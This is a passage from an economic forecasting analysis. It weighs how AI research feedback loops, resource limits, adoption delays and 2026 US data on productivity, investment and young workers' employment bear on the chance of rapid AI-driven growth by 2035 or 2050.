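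Better software partly answers this objection, because a discovery that halves the computing needed to train a model lets a laboratory run twice as many tests of the same kind. This helps much less if results on small models don't carry over to large ones, because laboratories then have to experiment at the largest scale their computing allows. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite other work that allows for the bottleneck and estimates between 0.5 and 2 software doublings per doubling of research effort. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and on computing for research, and they planned experiments to measure the elasticity directly. Until someone does, a forecaster should take both of their models seriously.

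The objection is weaker for 2050 than for the next few years, because chip production can grow a great deal in 24 years even without help from AI. Scarce computing power is more likely to turn a sudden explosion into a slower acceleration than to stop the research loop for good.

### Experiments that take time

Some steps take a fixed amount of time however many researchers work on them, such as a two-year test of whether a material corrodes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies how long each cycle of a feedback loop takes, from one improvement to the next. Changing the software tools around a model may take seconds, training a new model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking technology can take decades.

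Ord recounts an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of that research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the pace settles at four doublings a year, and computer speed grows 16-fold annually without ever becoming infinite.

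Ord proves that the model can reach infinity only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. This requirement is easy to miss in equations with no delay, because they treat every improvement as taking effect at once. The infinite output in the six-year simulation is therefore better read as a sign that growth would become very fast than as a forecast for year six.

This matters less for a forecast of severe change, because the high-impact outcome requires only 5 percent growth for five years, and progress far short of infinite can still cause that. Ord expects a period of accelerating progress, then fast but steady growth at the speed machines allow, and finally a plateau. Delays in the slowest essential steps are what would prevent severe change. If new robots or drugs always took ten years to test, faster software would help little before 2050.

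Trammell and Korinek describe a stricter possibility, in which research has to proceed one experiment at a time and its speed cannot exceed a fixed ceiling. More AI researchers would then only bring growth closer to the ceiling. Over the past century, growth stayed steady while the number of researchers rose enormously, which fits this theory as well as the theory that ideas get harder to find. But AI could raise the ceiling by running larger studies and combining their results better than separate human teams can.

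They also discuss two obstacles outside the laboratory. Inventors profit from an idea only until someone replaces it, so faster invention could reduce the reward for each idea and discourage investment in research. And some knowledge comes only from using technology in the real economy. If AI needs records of how people build houses or treat patients, the supply of useful data may grow no faster than the economy.

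### Energy and materials

A boom also needs electricity, metals and land, which can't be copied the way software can. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 percent. If machines did all the work and this share stayed at 5 percent, long-run growth would equal TFP growth divided by 0.05. With TFP growing 1 percent a year, output would grow 20 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent in an economy where labour earns 60 percent of income. Limited resources would stop growth from accelerating forever, but it could still far exceed 5 percent.

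The physical limits are also distant. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew 20 percent a year, it would take about 47 years to match that amount. Rare metals occur in low concentrations in much of the Earth's crust, so mining companies can extract more with enough energy.

Energy suppliers can't expand quickly, because power stations, grids and mines take years to build. Other inputs also can't easily replace energy over short periods, when the elasticity of substitution is well below one. During a sudden boom, the resource share would therefore probably rise above 5 percent and slow growth. Over decades, users and suppliers adapt much more, and the elasticity rises. Limited energy supply is therefore a strong objection to an explosion within two or three years of a breakthrough, but a weaker one to a high-impact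 outcome by 2050.

### A model of the whole cycle

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates these loops together with several of the obstacles. One part turns investment in chips and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. A second part uses effective compute to determine how many tasks AI can do and how much of each. The third part calculates the resulting output, some of which goes back into AI. The model assumes that expanding too quickly is costly. Users can change its assumptions on a website and can add a resource whose supply never grows.

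This makes investment respond to AI's success, whereas the Anthropic Institute's scenarios set AI's progress in advance. Tadepalli reports a baseline elasticity between tasks of 0.61, so weak links also have some effect. Users can see what happens if displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, or if they all stop working.

The main criticism of the model is its assumption that enough computing power will eventually automate any task. It does not distinguish cognitive tasks, such as writing a contract, from physical ones, such as rewiring a house, so it treats robots as a result of buying more chips instead of a separate problem. The user has to choose how much effective compute full automation takes, which nobody knows. The model's developers acknowledge that it also leaves out the supply of training data, the appearance of new tasks, and progress in technologies other than AI.

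The investment decisions are unrealistic too. In the basic version, a single planner who knows the future sets investment for the whole economy to maximise the value of consumption over time. Actual investors disagree about AI and may stop funding it after a few bad years. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which would tend to reduce investment. *GATE* is useful for showing which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but its projections of fast growth are weak evidence that an explosion will happen.

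### From better AI to a larger economy

An explosion in software would not by itself cause an explosion in output. Ord points out that even unlimited computing efficiency might leave AI bad at tasks that no program can score. AI would also still need robots to do physical work. Automating office work alone would make the country at most about 2.7 times as rich. A software explosion would matter to the forecast mostly because it could bring office automation and capable robots sooner.

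Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. They considered nine objections and found none decisive, although they thought regulation could prevent explosive growth if countries kept it in place worldwide. Their estimate doesn't apply directly to 2050, because that date leaves far less time for robots, factories and power supplies to grow. But they set the threshold at 30 percent growth, while a high-impact outcome requires only 5 percent.

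The production loop could reach the lower bar by 2050 only if large numbers of robots were at work by about 2045. Suppose that at the end of 2045 the United States has 165 million human workers and 10 million robots that can each do one person's work, and that the number of robots doubles every two years. By the end of 2050 there would be 57 million robots, and the combined workforce would have grown by 27 percent. Including about 1.7 percent a year of ordinary growth, output per person would grow by 6.5 percent a year if other equipment kept pace with the workforce, and by 4.6 percent if it did not.

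## Estimating the delay between capability and economic effect

AI that can finish a month-long office project adds nothing to GDP until people use it for such work. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use, took decades for the most important technologies of the past. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both when AI will be able to do the work and how much later economic growth will speed up as a result.

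### The electric motor and the factory

Thomas Edison's electric lamp dates from 1879, and the first power stations opened soon after. Twenty years later, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power. Their share reached half around 1920, and the big gains in productivity came in the following decade. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this 40-year delay to explain why computers had so far done little to raise measured productivity.

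In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Some machines had to stand close to the engine, even when that disrupted the flow of work. History News Network recounts that many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, and productivity barely improved. The gains came once each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, build lighter, single-floor factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Workers who could start and stop their own machines also needed more training and different contracts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the jump in US manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory, which saved capital as well as labour.

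Offices can adopt AI more easily than factories adopted motors, because anyone with a browser can start using it the day it is released. A factory owner in 1900 also had a good reason to wait if the steam engine still worked. Forty years is therefore probably too long an estimate for office work, but it is a better guide for robots, which somebody has to build, install and make room for.

### The productivity J-curve

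Statisticians count a new computer as investment, but mostly leave out the time staff spend redesigning their work around it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this distorts measured productivity. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $20 million of services a year, then has ten of them spend two years reorganising it around AI. Sales fall to $18 million a year. The ten are creating something of lasting value, but the firm doesn't sell it, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the firm later sells $23 million a year with the same staff, measured productivity rises 28 percent from its low point. Part of that rise is the return on an investment that never appeared in the statistics. On a chart, the dip and the later climb look like a J.

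Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that counting this hidden investment for computer hardware and software raised US total factor productivity (TFP) at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official level. Spread over 40 years, that is less than 0.4 percentage points a year. An error of that size could hide a moderate effect of AI for a while, but hardly growth of 5 percent.

### How much firms use AI

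Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had used it in any business function rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Bureau results tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. An earlier question asked only about AI in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

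The Bureau has since changed the wording again. As Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, an executive order required it to ask about "Super Intelligence" from 19 October. The new wording seems to have made little difference, since 25.0 percent said yes in the survey for the two weeks to 1 November.

About 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI by October, compared with 23 percent of those with fewer than five. Industries differ even more. In May the share was 39.7 percent in the information sector and around 14 percent in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Other measures give much higher totals. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September.

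None of these figures is the share of *work* done with AI, which is far smaller.

| What is counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 25% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who used it every day in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |
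| Work hours spent using AI | January to February 2026 | 5.2% |

The second row comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper. The figures for workers are in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, and the figure for hours is a St. Louis Fed estimate reported by TechInformed.

A firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee in a thousand asked a chatbot one question. In their working paper, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) find that 57 percent of the firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Two-thirds use it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent have replaced only a small number. Only about a tenth of the businesses contacted answered the survey, so these figures are less certain than the sample size suggests.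 But a separate survey also suggests that use is limited. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that 69 percent of firms in four countries used AI, though their executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Even the 5.2 percent is not the share of work that AI does, because a person is also working during those hours. But it could understate AI's importance, since AI can draft in a minute what used to take an hour.

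### Fitting an adoption curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant are left. The standard formula for this S-shaped curve is

share = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where *t* is the date, C is the highest share the technology will ever reach, *m* is the date at which it gets halfway there, and *r* is the speed. If C is 100 percent, the odds of use, share / (1 − share), grow by a factor of e^r every year.

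Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used AI in 10 percent of the instances of the tasks it affects. That makes the odds 1 to 9, so use would reach 50 percent ln 9 / *r* years later, where *r* is the speed of adoption. Estimating *r* requires other data. Factory motors went from 5 to 50 percent in about 20 years, which gives an *r* of 0.15. Daily use of AI at work rose from 9.1 to 12 percent in the year to November 2025, which gives 0.3. Both Census Bureau series on firms give about 0.5.

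| Speed | Based on | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | Reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (*r* = 0.15) | Electric motors in factories | 18% | 32% | 2041 |
| Middle (*r* = 0.3) | Workers who use AI daily | 30% | 66% | 2033 |
| Fast (*r* = 0.5) | Firms that use AI at all | 51% | 93% | 2030 |

The middle speed deserves the most weight because daily use is a closer measure of the share of work done with AI than a firm's first experiment is, though it rests on a single year of data. The ceiling matters more on the fast path than on the slow one. If people never used AI for more than 60 percent of these instances, the fast path would reach 57 percent in 2035 instead of 93, and the slow path would reach 27 percent instead of 32.

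Firms' own plans provide a check on forecasts of AI use over the next few months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau they expected to use AI within six months. The actual share exceeded that range by October. In 2023, by contrast, firms overestimated growth. They expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed.

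### Liability and licensing

Suppose AI saves a clinic $50 per case, but a serious mistake costs $100,000 in damages. The clinic loses money if AI makes more than one extra serious mistake per 2,000 cases compared with its doctors. Because such mistakes are rare, the clinic needs evidence from many thousands of cases to measure the difference. Where the law requires a licensed person to approve each decision, the clinic also has to keep paying for that person's time.

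Malpractice law and professional codes have done little to stop doctors from consulting AI, but they are a much bigger obstacle to treating patients without a doctor. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The figures are hard to reconcile and both are old, but in both cases the doctor remained responsible for the decision. Most of the savings in the faster economic scenarios, however, come from AI that works without a person.

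### Data centres and power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on capital projects in 2025, about 1.3 percent of US GDP. Building data centres also depends on the supply of equipment and labour. The investment firm Sequoia points out that each one needs dozens of industrial products, such as generators and cooling units, and that a delay in any of them delays the whole project. Skilled construction workers may also be scarce.

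Local opposition is a newer obstacle. In November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in local ballots. Companies can still build in other towns or abroad, so the votes are more likely to raise costs and delay construction by months than to stop it. That would change if states passed similar rules.

Construction delays also matter less for work that AI can already do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If that continues, existing data centres could do nine times as much of the same work after two years. A shortage of buildings and power would mainly slow down training new models and running the most expensive ones.

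### Training and reorganisation

People in similar jobs use AI to very different degrees. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of workers which tasks they use it for. In 80 percent of occupations, and for 40 percent of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers use it. But the share of tasks for which at least half of workers use it is below 3 percent, according to their summary for the St. Louis Fed. Measures of how well AI suits a job explain only about half of the variation between workers. Much of the rest is presumably habit and skill, so use could grow a lot without better AI if other workers caught up with the colleagues who use it most.

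Reorganising a firm takes longer than learning to use a tool. The management scholar Ethan Mollick has argued that companies hold AI back by fitting it into their existing structures and applying cautious IT rules, much as factory owners once attached electric motors to drive shafts built for steam engines. Microsoft cites this argument approvingly, although, as a seller of AI, it has an obvious interest in blaming disappointing results on how its customers are organised.

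### Public resistance

In a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, 57 percent of Americans had used AI tools, but only 14 percent trusted the information they got from them, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*. Distrust doesn't stop people from using a chatbot when they can ignore a bad answer. It could matter more when the choice is between a human nurse and a robot, or when voters decide whether a machine may teach a class. The evidence on this is thin and mostly predates the current models. The votes on data centres are the clearest sign so far that opposition to AI can turn into binding rules.

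### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made the best-known case for long delays in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect the economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, even if AI keeps improving quickly. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk describe four stages that a technology passes through: new methods, useful products, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. Better AI speeds up the first stage, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the limits lie outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

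They also doubt the usual evidence of rapid adoption. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, but by their account it took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Some of AI's gains may also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many motions, neither is better off and the case takes no less time.

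The AI Futures Project, a group that expects superintelligence within about a decade, replies that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most careful institutions. Hospitals took years to adopt earlier prediction software because each purchase needed meetings, contracts and training, whereas doctors just started typing questions into ChatGPT. The group also expects AI to help organizations adopt it, for example by planning how to refit factories and finding ways through red tape. This is plausible for writing software and training materials, but less convincing for a drug trial or a court ruling, where much of the delay is deliberate.

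New firms could also replace slow ones, a process the economist Joseph Schumpeter described. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes a note in which the trading firm Citadel Securities argues that AI's ability to improve itself does not make companies adopt it any faster. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use at younger firms, which is some evidence that such replacement could happen. But if firms built around AI had 1 percent of the market today and their sales relative to everyone else's grew 30 percent a year, they would need about 17 years to reach half the market, which would be too late for 2035 but in time for 2050.

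*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by the two camps in Asterisk, says that AI will spread fairly gradually until it can do virtually everything that top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps also agree that the world would not stay normal if such AI were developed and deployed within ten years. Such an AI could join a firm much as a new employee does, without the firm having to reorganize around it. The dispute is therefore largely about whether anyone can build it in a laboratory, or only through years of slow trial and error in real workplaces, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

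### Turning delay into dates

The adoption curve gives delays of about 4, 7 and 15 years between 10 percent and 50 percent use. A forecaster can count these delays from the milestone in the capability estimate, when AI can complete most month-long computer projects well and cheaply. The delays are a reasonable guess even though adoption of a new capability starts below 10 percent, because firms that already use AI will have done some of the groundwork.

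Growth is fastest around the halfway point of the curve, and the best five years end two and a half years after it. To meet a deadline, AI therefore has to arrive by

deadline − 2.5 years − delay

The capability estimate gave a 35 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2030, 37 percent for 2031 to 2040, and 28 percent for later or never. The table assumes that 15 of the 35 percentage points fall before mid-2029, that the 37 points are spread evenly over their decade, and that 10 of the 28 points are spread evenly over the 2040s.

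| Delay | Latest arrival for 2035 | Chance of arriving in time | Latest arrival for 2050 | Chance of arriving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | mid-2033 | 44% | mid-2048 | 80% |
| 4 years | mid-2029 | 15% | mid-2044 | 76% |
| 7 years | mid-2026 | none | mid-2041 | 73% |
| 15 years | mid-2018 | none | mid-2033 | 44% |

With weights of 30, 45 and 25 percent on the three delays, the chance that AI arrives in time is about 5 percent for 2035 and 66 percent for 2050. These are not probabilities of a high-impact outcome, because AI could arrive in time and still raise growth too little. The 2035 figure is somewhat too low, since simpler AI that firms already have could speed up growth before the milestone, as it does in the substantial scenario.

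AI that improves quickly would also be easier to install, so the sooner transformative AI arrives, the shorter the delay before it affects the economy will probably be. Compared with treating arrival date and delay as independent, this raises the chance of severe economy-wide change by 2035 and lowers the chance by 2050.

Slow adoption spreads the same gain over more years, in addition to the postponement considered so far. This matters because a high-impact outcome requires fast growth. Suppose AI eventually takes over half of human work. By the earlier calculation with an elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by 48 percent if displaced workers moved to other tasks, and by 169 percent if capital also grew in step with output. The table assumes that the gain builds up in line with adoption, and adds ordinary growth of 1.67 percent a year.

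| Speed of adoption | Share of the gain in the best five years | Yearly growth in those years, 48% gain | Yearly growth in those years, 169% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 19% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| Middle | 36% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| Fast | 55% | 6.2% | 13.5% |

If the eventual gain is large, growth passes 5 percent at any of these speeds, and delay lowers the probability of a high-impact outcome by 2050 only if it pushes the five years of fastest growth past that date. If the gain is smaller, growth passes 5 percent only with fast adoption. At the other two speeds, the country would eventually become just as rich but would never grow fast enough for a high-impact outcome.

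## Reading the economic data so far

By 2026, AI was not used for enough work to change the national statistics much. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios in mid-2026 with AI in use for 1.4 percent of work. By their formula, that gives a total gain in total factor productivity (TFP) of only 0.25 to 0.4 percent, depending on how much AI saves each time it is used. A gain that small is hard to separate in the official figures from the effects of recessions, recoveries, data revisions and a huge boom in data-centre construction.

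### Growth and productivity in late 2026

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis release *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, which rarely happens. Growth was 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, the economy grew by about 2.2 percent, close to normal. Estimates for the fourth quarter, collected by Chinn (2026) in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, showed growth slowing to 2.9 percent.

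Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure for detecting AI's effects than total output because it excludes growth from longer hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that productivity in nonfarm business rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter. It has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 but close to the 2.2 percent a year since 1947.

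The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve, mostly in June. They conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small and that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread, but they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

Part of the pickup may reflect strong demand rather than better technology. When demand is strong, a factory may run its machines for longer and a restaurant may serve more customers with the same staff, so measured productivity rises although nobody has learned a better way to work. The San Francisco Fed publishes a TFP series that tries to remove this effect. As the think tank CSIS points out in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, that series rose by only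 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5 percent. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of demand, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, which TFP leaves out by design. But it is a good reason not to credit AI with the rise in labour productivity.

Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0 percent over the year to the third quarter, which would be remarkable if it lasted. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1 percent and has grown only 0.3 percent a year since 2019, so there is no sign yet that robots are transforming factories.

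Revisions to productivity data are about as large as the AI effect that forecasters are looking for. In one month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth over the past year from 2.1 percent to 2.4 percent, a change similar in size to AI's estimated contribution to total factor productivity so far. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau had estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025. In December it called 4.9 percent the highest rate since 2020, so it must have lowered the 5.2 percent figure by then.

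### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies spend on data centres and their equipment, which adds to GDP while they are building. People then use AI to produce more, which adds to GDP for as long as they do. A building boom could happen even if AI turned out to be useless, as long as investors expected otherwise, so only the gain from use is direct evidence about transformative AI.

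GDP counts spending and then subtracts imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company builds a $10 billion data centre in the United States and buys $7.5 billion of the equipment abroad, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7.5 billion, so GDP rises by only $2.5 billion. Statisticians subtract imports because the investment figure includes equipment made abroad. Any computing services the data centre later sells count as American output.

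In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman puts US spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for domestic producers. He also used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the US economy without the boom. In that simulation, the boom adds 0.3 percent to GDP and lowers unemployment by 0.1 percentage point.

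The rise in share prices had a similar effect, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the two effects raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. That amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra yearly growth since mid-2024, whereas a high-impact outcome would need roughly 3.

The boom also displaced some other spending. The economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand raised interest rates, which discouraged other construction. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, although AI is probably not the only reason.

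These figures are hard to reconcile with a widely repeated figure from the year before. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. That figure covers more than AI and doesn't subtract imported equipment. Furman also warned that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have made up perhaps half of the lost growth.

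Furman's newer estimate could be too low. He notes in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because economists fitted it to calm periods. If the true effect were twice as large, it would still be just over half a percentage point of growth a year.

AI construction could grow much larger. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that it will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. Even if American producers supplied half of that, it would be only 1.8 percent of GDP, and spending raises growth only while it is rising. Construction alone therefore can't produce five years of 5 percent growth. An end to the boom would hurt investors, but it would be weak evidence about what AI can do. In Furman's simulation, if the boom ended and AI stocks lost their gains, growth would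 be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower the year after.

Prices show the boom more clearly than output does. Carollo and colleagues find that prices rose sharply for memory chips and other goods that data centres need. Software prices also rose, perhaps partly because of new AI features, and together these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation.

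### Young workers in exposed jobs

Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic and a co-author of its scenarios, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a month earlier that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

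The best-known evidence of an effect concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew about 10 percent. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

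The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025, so the gap has widened. The first version of the paper reported 13 percent, but it used a different method. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do a task outright, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly work alongside it. This pattern is the strongest reason to suspect AI, because a general slowdown in office hiring would not obviously depend on how people use a chatbot.

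Critics have proposed several other explanations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested most of them. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. It covers firms with records since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Relative fall in employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
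| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, which could be chance |

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet point to the rise in interest rates in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Allowing for that rise makes no difference here, but the available measure mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI in data from online professional profiles and job adverts. Remote work accounts for little of the apparent effect in the payroll data, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

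Education is the most serious problem for the study. It could be a separate cause, for example if the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared. But AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. That effect could be anywhere between 9 and 18 points, or outside that range if other factors are involved.

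Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already in decline before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that these jobs boomed during the pandemic and then lost ground. But by late 2022 their relative position was back to its 2018–19 level, and it has since fallen about 17 points further, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

National data also show a much weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, whose margin of error includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. ADP's customers are larger than the average firm, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small firms outside the sample. The paper describes its results as early signs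 rather than estimates of what AI caused.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would barely count toward the employment threshold for a high-impact outcome. The gap is about 12 percent of jobs for people aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the sample, so it is little more than 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. The threshold also covers ages 25 to 54, which leaves out most of the affected group. The study matters more because it may show what will happen to older workers when AI can do harder tasks.

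### How much quiet data should change a forecast

Apart from the investment boom, the data for 2026 show little change. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek and colleagues therefore think the small effects on jobs so far could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that the country is at the very beginning of a much larger change.

A likelihood ratio measures how far an observation favours one of these readings over another. Suppose the chance of the data showing this little change in 2026 is 95 percent if the country is heading for a moderate-impact outcome by 2050 and 80 percent if it is heading for a high-impact one. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84. A forecaster who starts with a 20 percent chance of a high-impact outcome has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.84 gives new odds of 0.21, a probability of about 17 percent.

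Strong signs of economic change in the data would have moved the forecast much further. On the same assumptions, the chance of seeing them was 5 percent on the moderate path and 20 percent on the high-impact path. That ratio of 4 would have raised the probability of the high-impact path from 20 to 50 percent.

The 80 percent is a judgement. The scenarios give it less support than they seem to, because all three start from the same point in mid-2026 and could hardly differ much before 2027. Someone who thinks a country heading for severe change would probably show more signs of it by now might use 50 percent, which lowers the forecast to about 12 percent. But if the results on young workers are 1.2 times as probable on the high-impact path, they almost exactly cancel out the effect of the quiet national data.

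Quiet data are stronger evidence against a high-impact outcome by an early date than by a later one. A high-impact outcome by 2035 requires growth to pick up within about five years, so the chance of a quiet 2026 on that path might be only 60 percent. A starting probability of 5 percent would then fall to about 3 percent. Quiet data also become stronger evidence the longer they continue. If the data were still quiet in 2030, and the chance of that were 90 percent on the moderate path and 45 percent on the path to severe change by 2050, a 20 percent forecast of severe change by 2050 would fall to 11 percent.

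### Series to watch

The levels in the table come mostly from the modest and substantial scenarios. They are rough guides, and a value between the two columns should change a forecast very little.

| Series | Latest figure | Consistent with moderate impact | Sign of high impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth, nonfarm business | 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 1.5–3% a year, 2028–2030 | Above 4% a year, 2028–2030 |
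| Labour share, nonfarm business | 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026 | About 52% at the start of 2030 | Below 49% at the start of 2030 |
| Employment in management, professional, sales and office jobs | Starting point: mid-2026 | Within 1% of that level at the start of 2030 | At least 4% lower, while other employment grows |
| Long-term real interest rates | Starting point: late 2026 | Less than half a point higher in 2030 | More than 1.5 points higher for at least a year by 2030 |
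| Robots that can each do one person's general physical work | Trials only | Far fewer than 300,000 at the end of 2035 | 55,000 at the end of 2030 and 300,000 at the end of 2035 |

Productivity growth is the most direct measure of AI's use, but the business cycle affects it strongly. It can jump when demand recovers faster than firms hire, or when the least productive workers lose their jobs in a recession. A three-year average removes much of this noise, but a forecaster who waits for one will recognise a real acceleration late.

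The labour share is already at its lowest since the series began in 1947. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share has been falling for decades and such a series often sets new lows. The share also falls when prices and profits rise faster than pay, as they often do early in a recovery. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the share differently from Korinek and colleagues, who start at 60 percent, so the table applies the proportional changes in their scenarios to the official figure.

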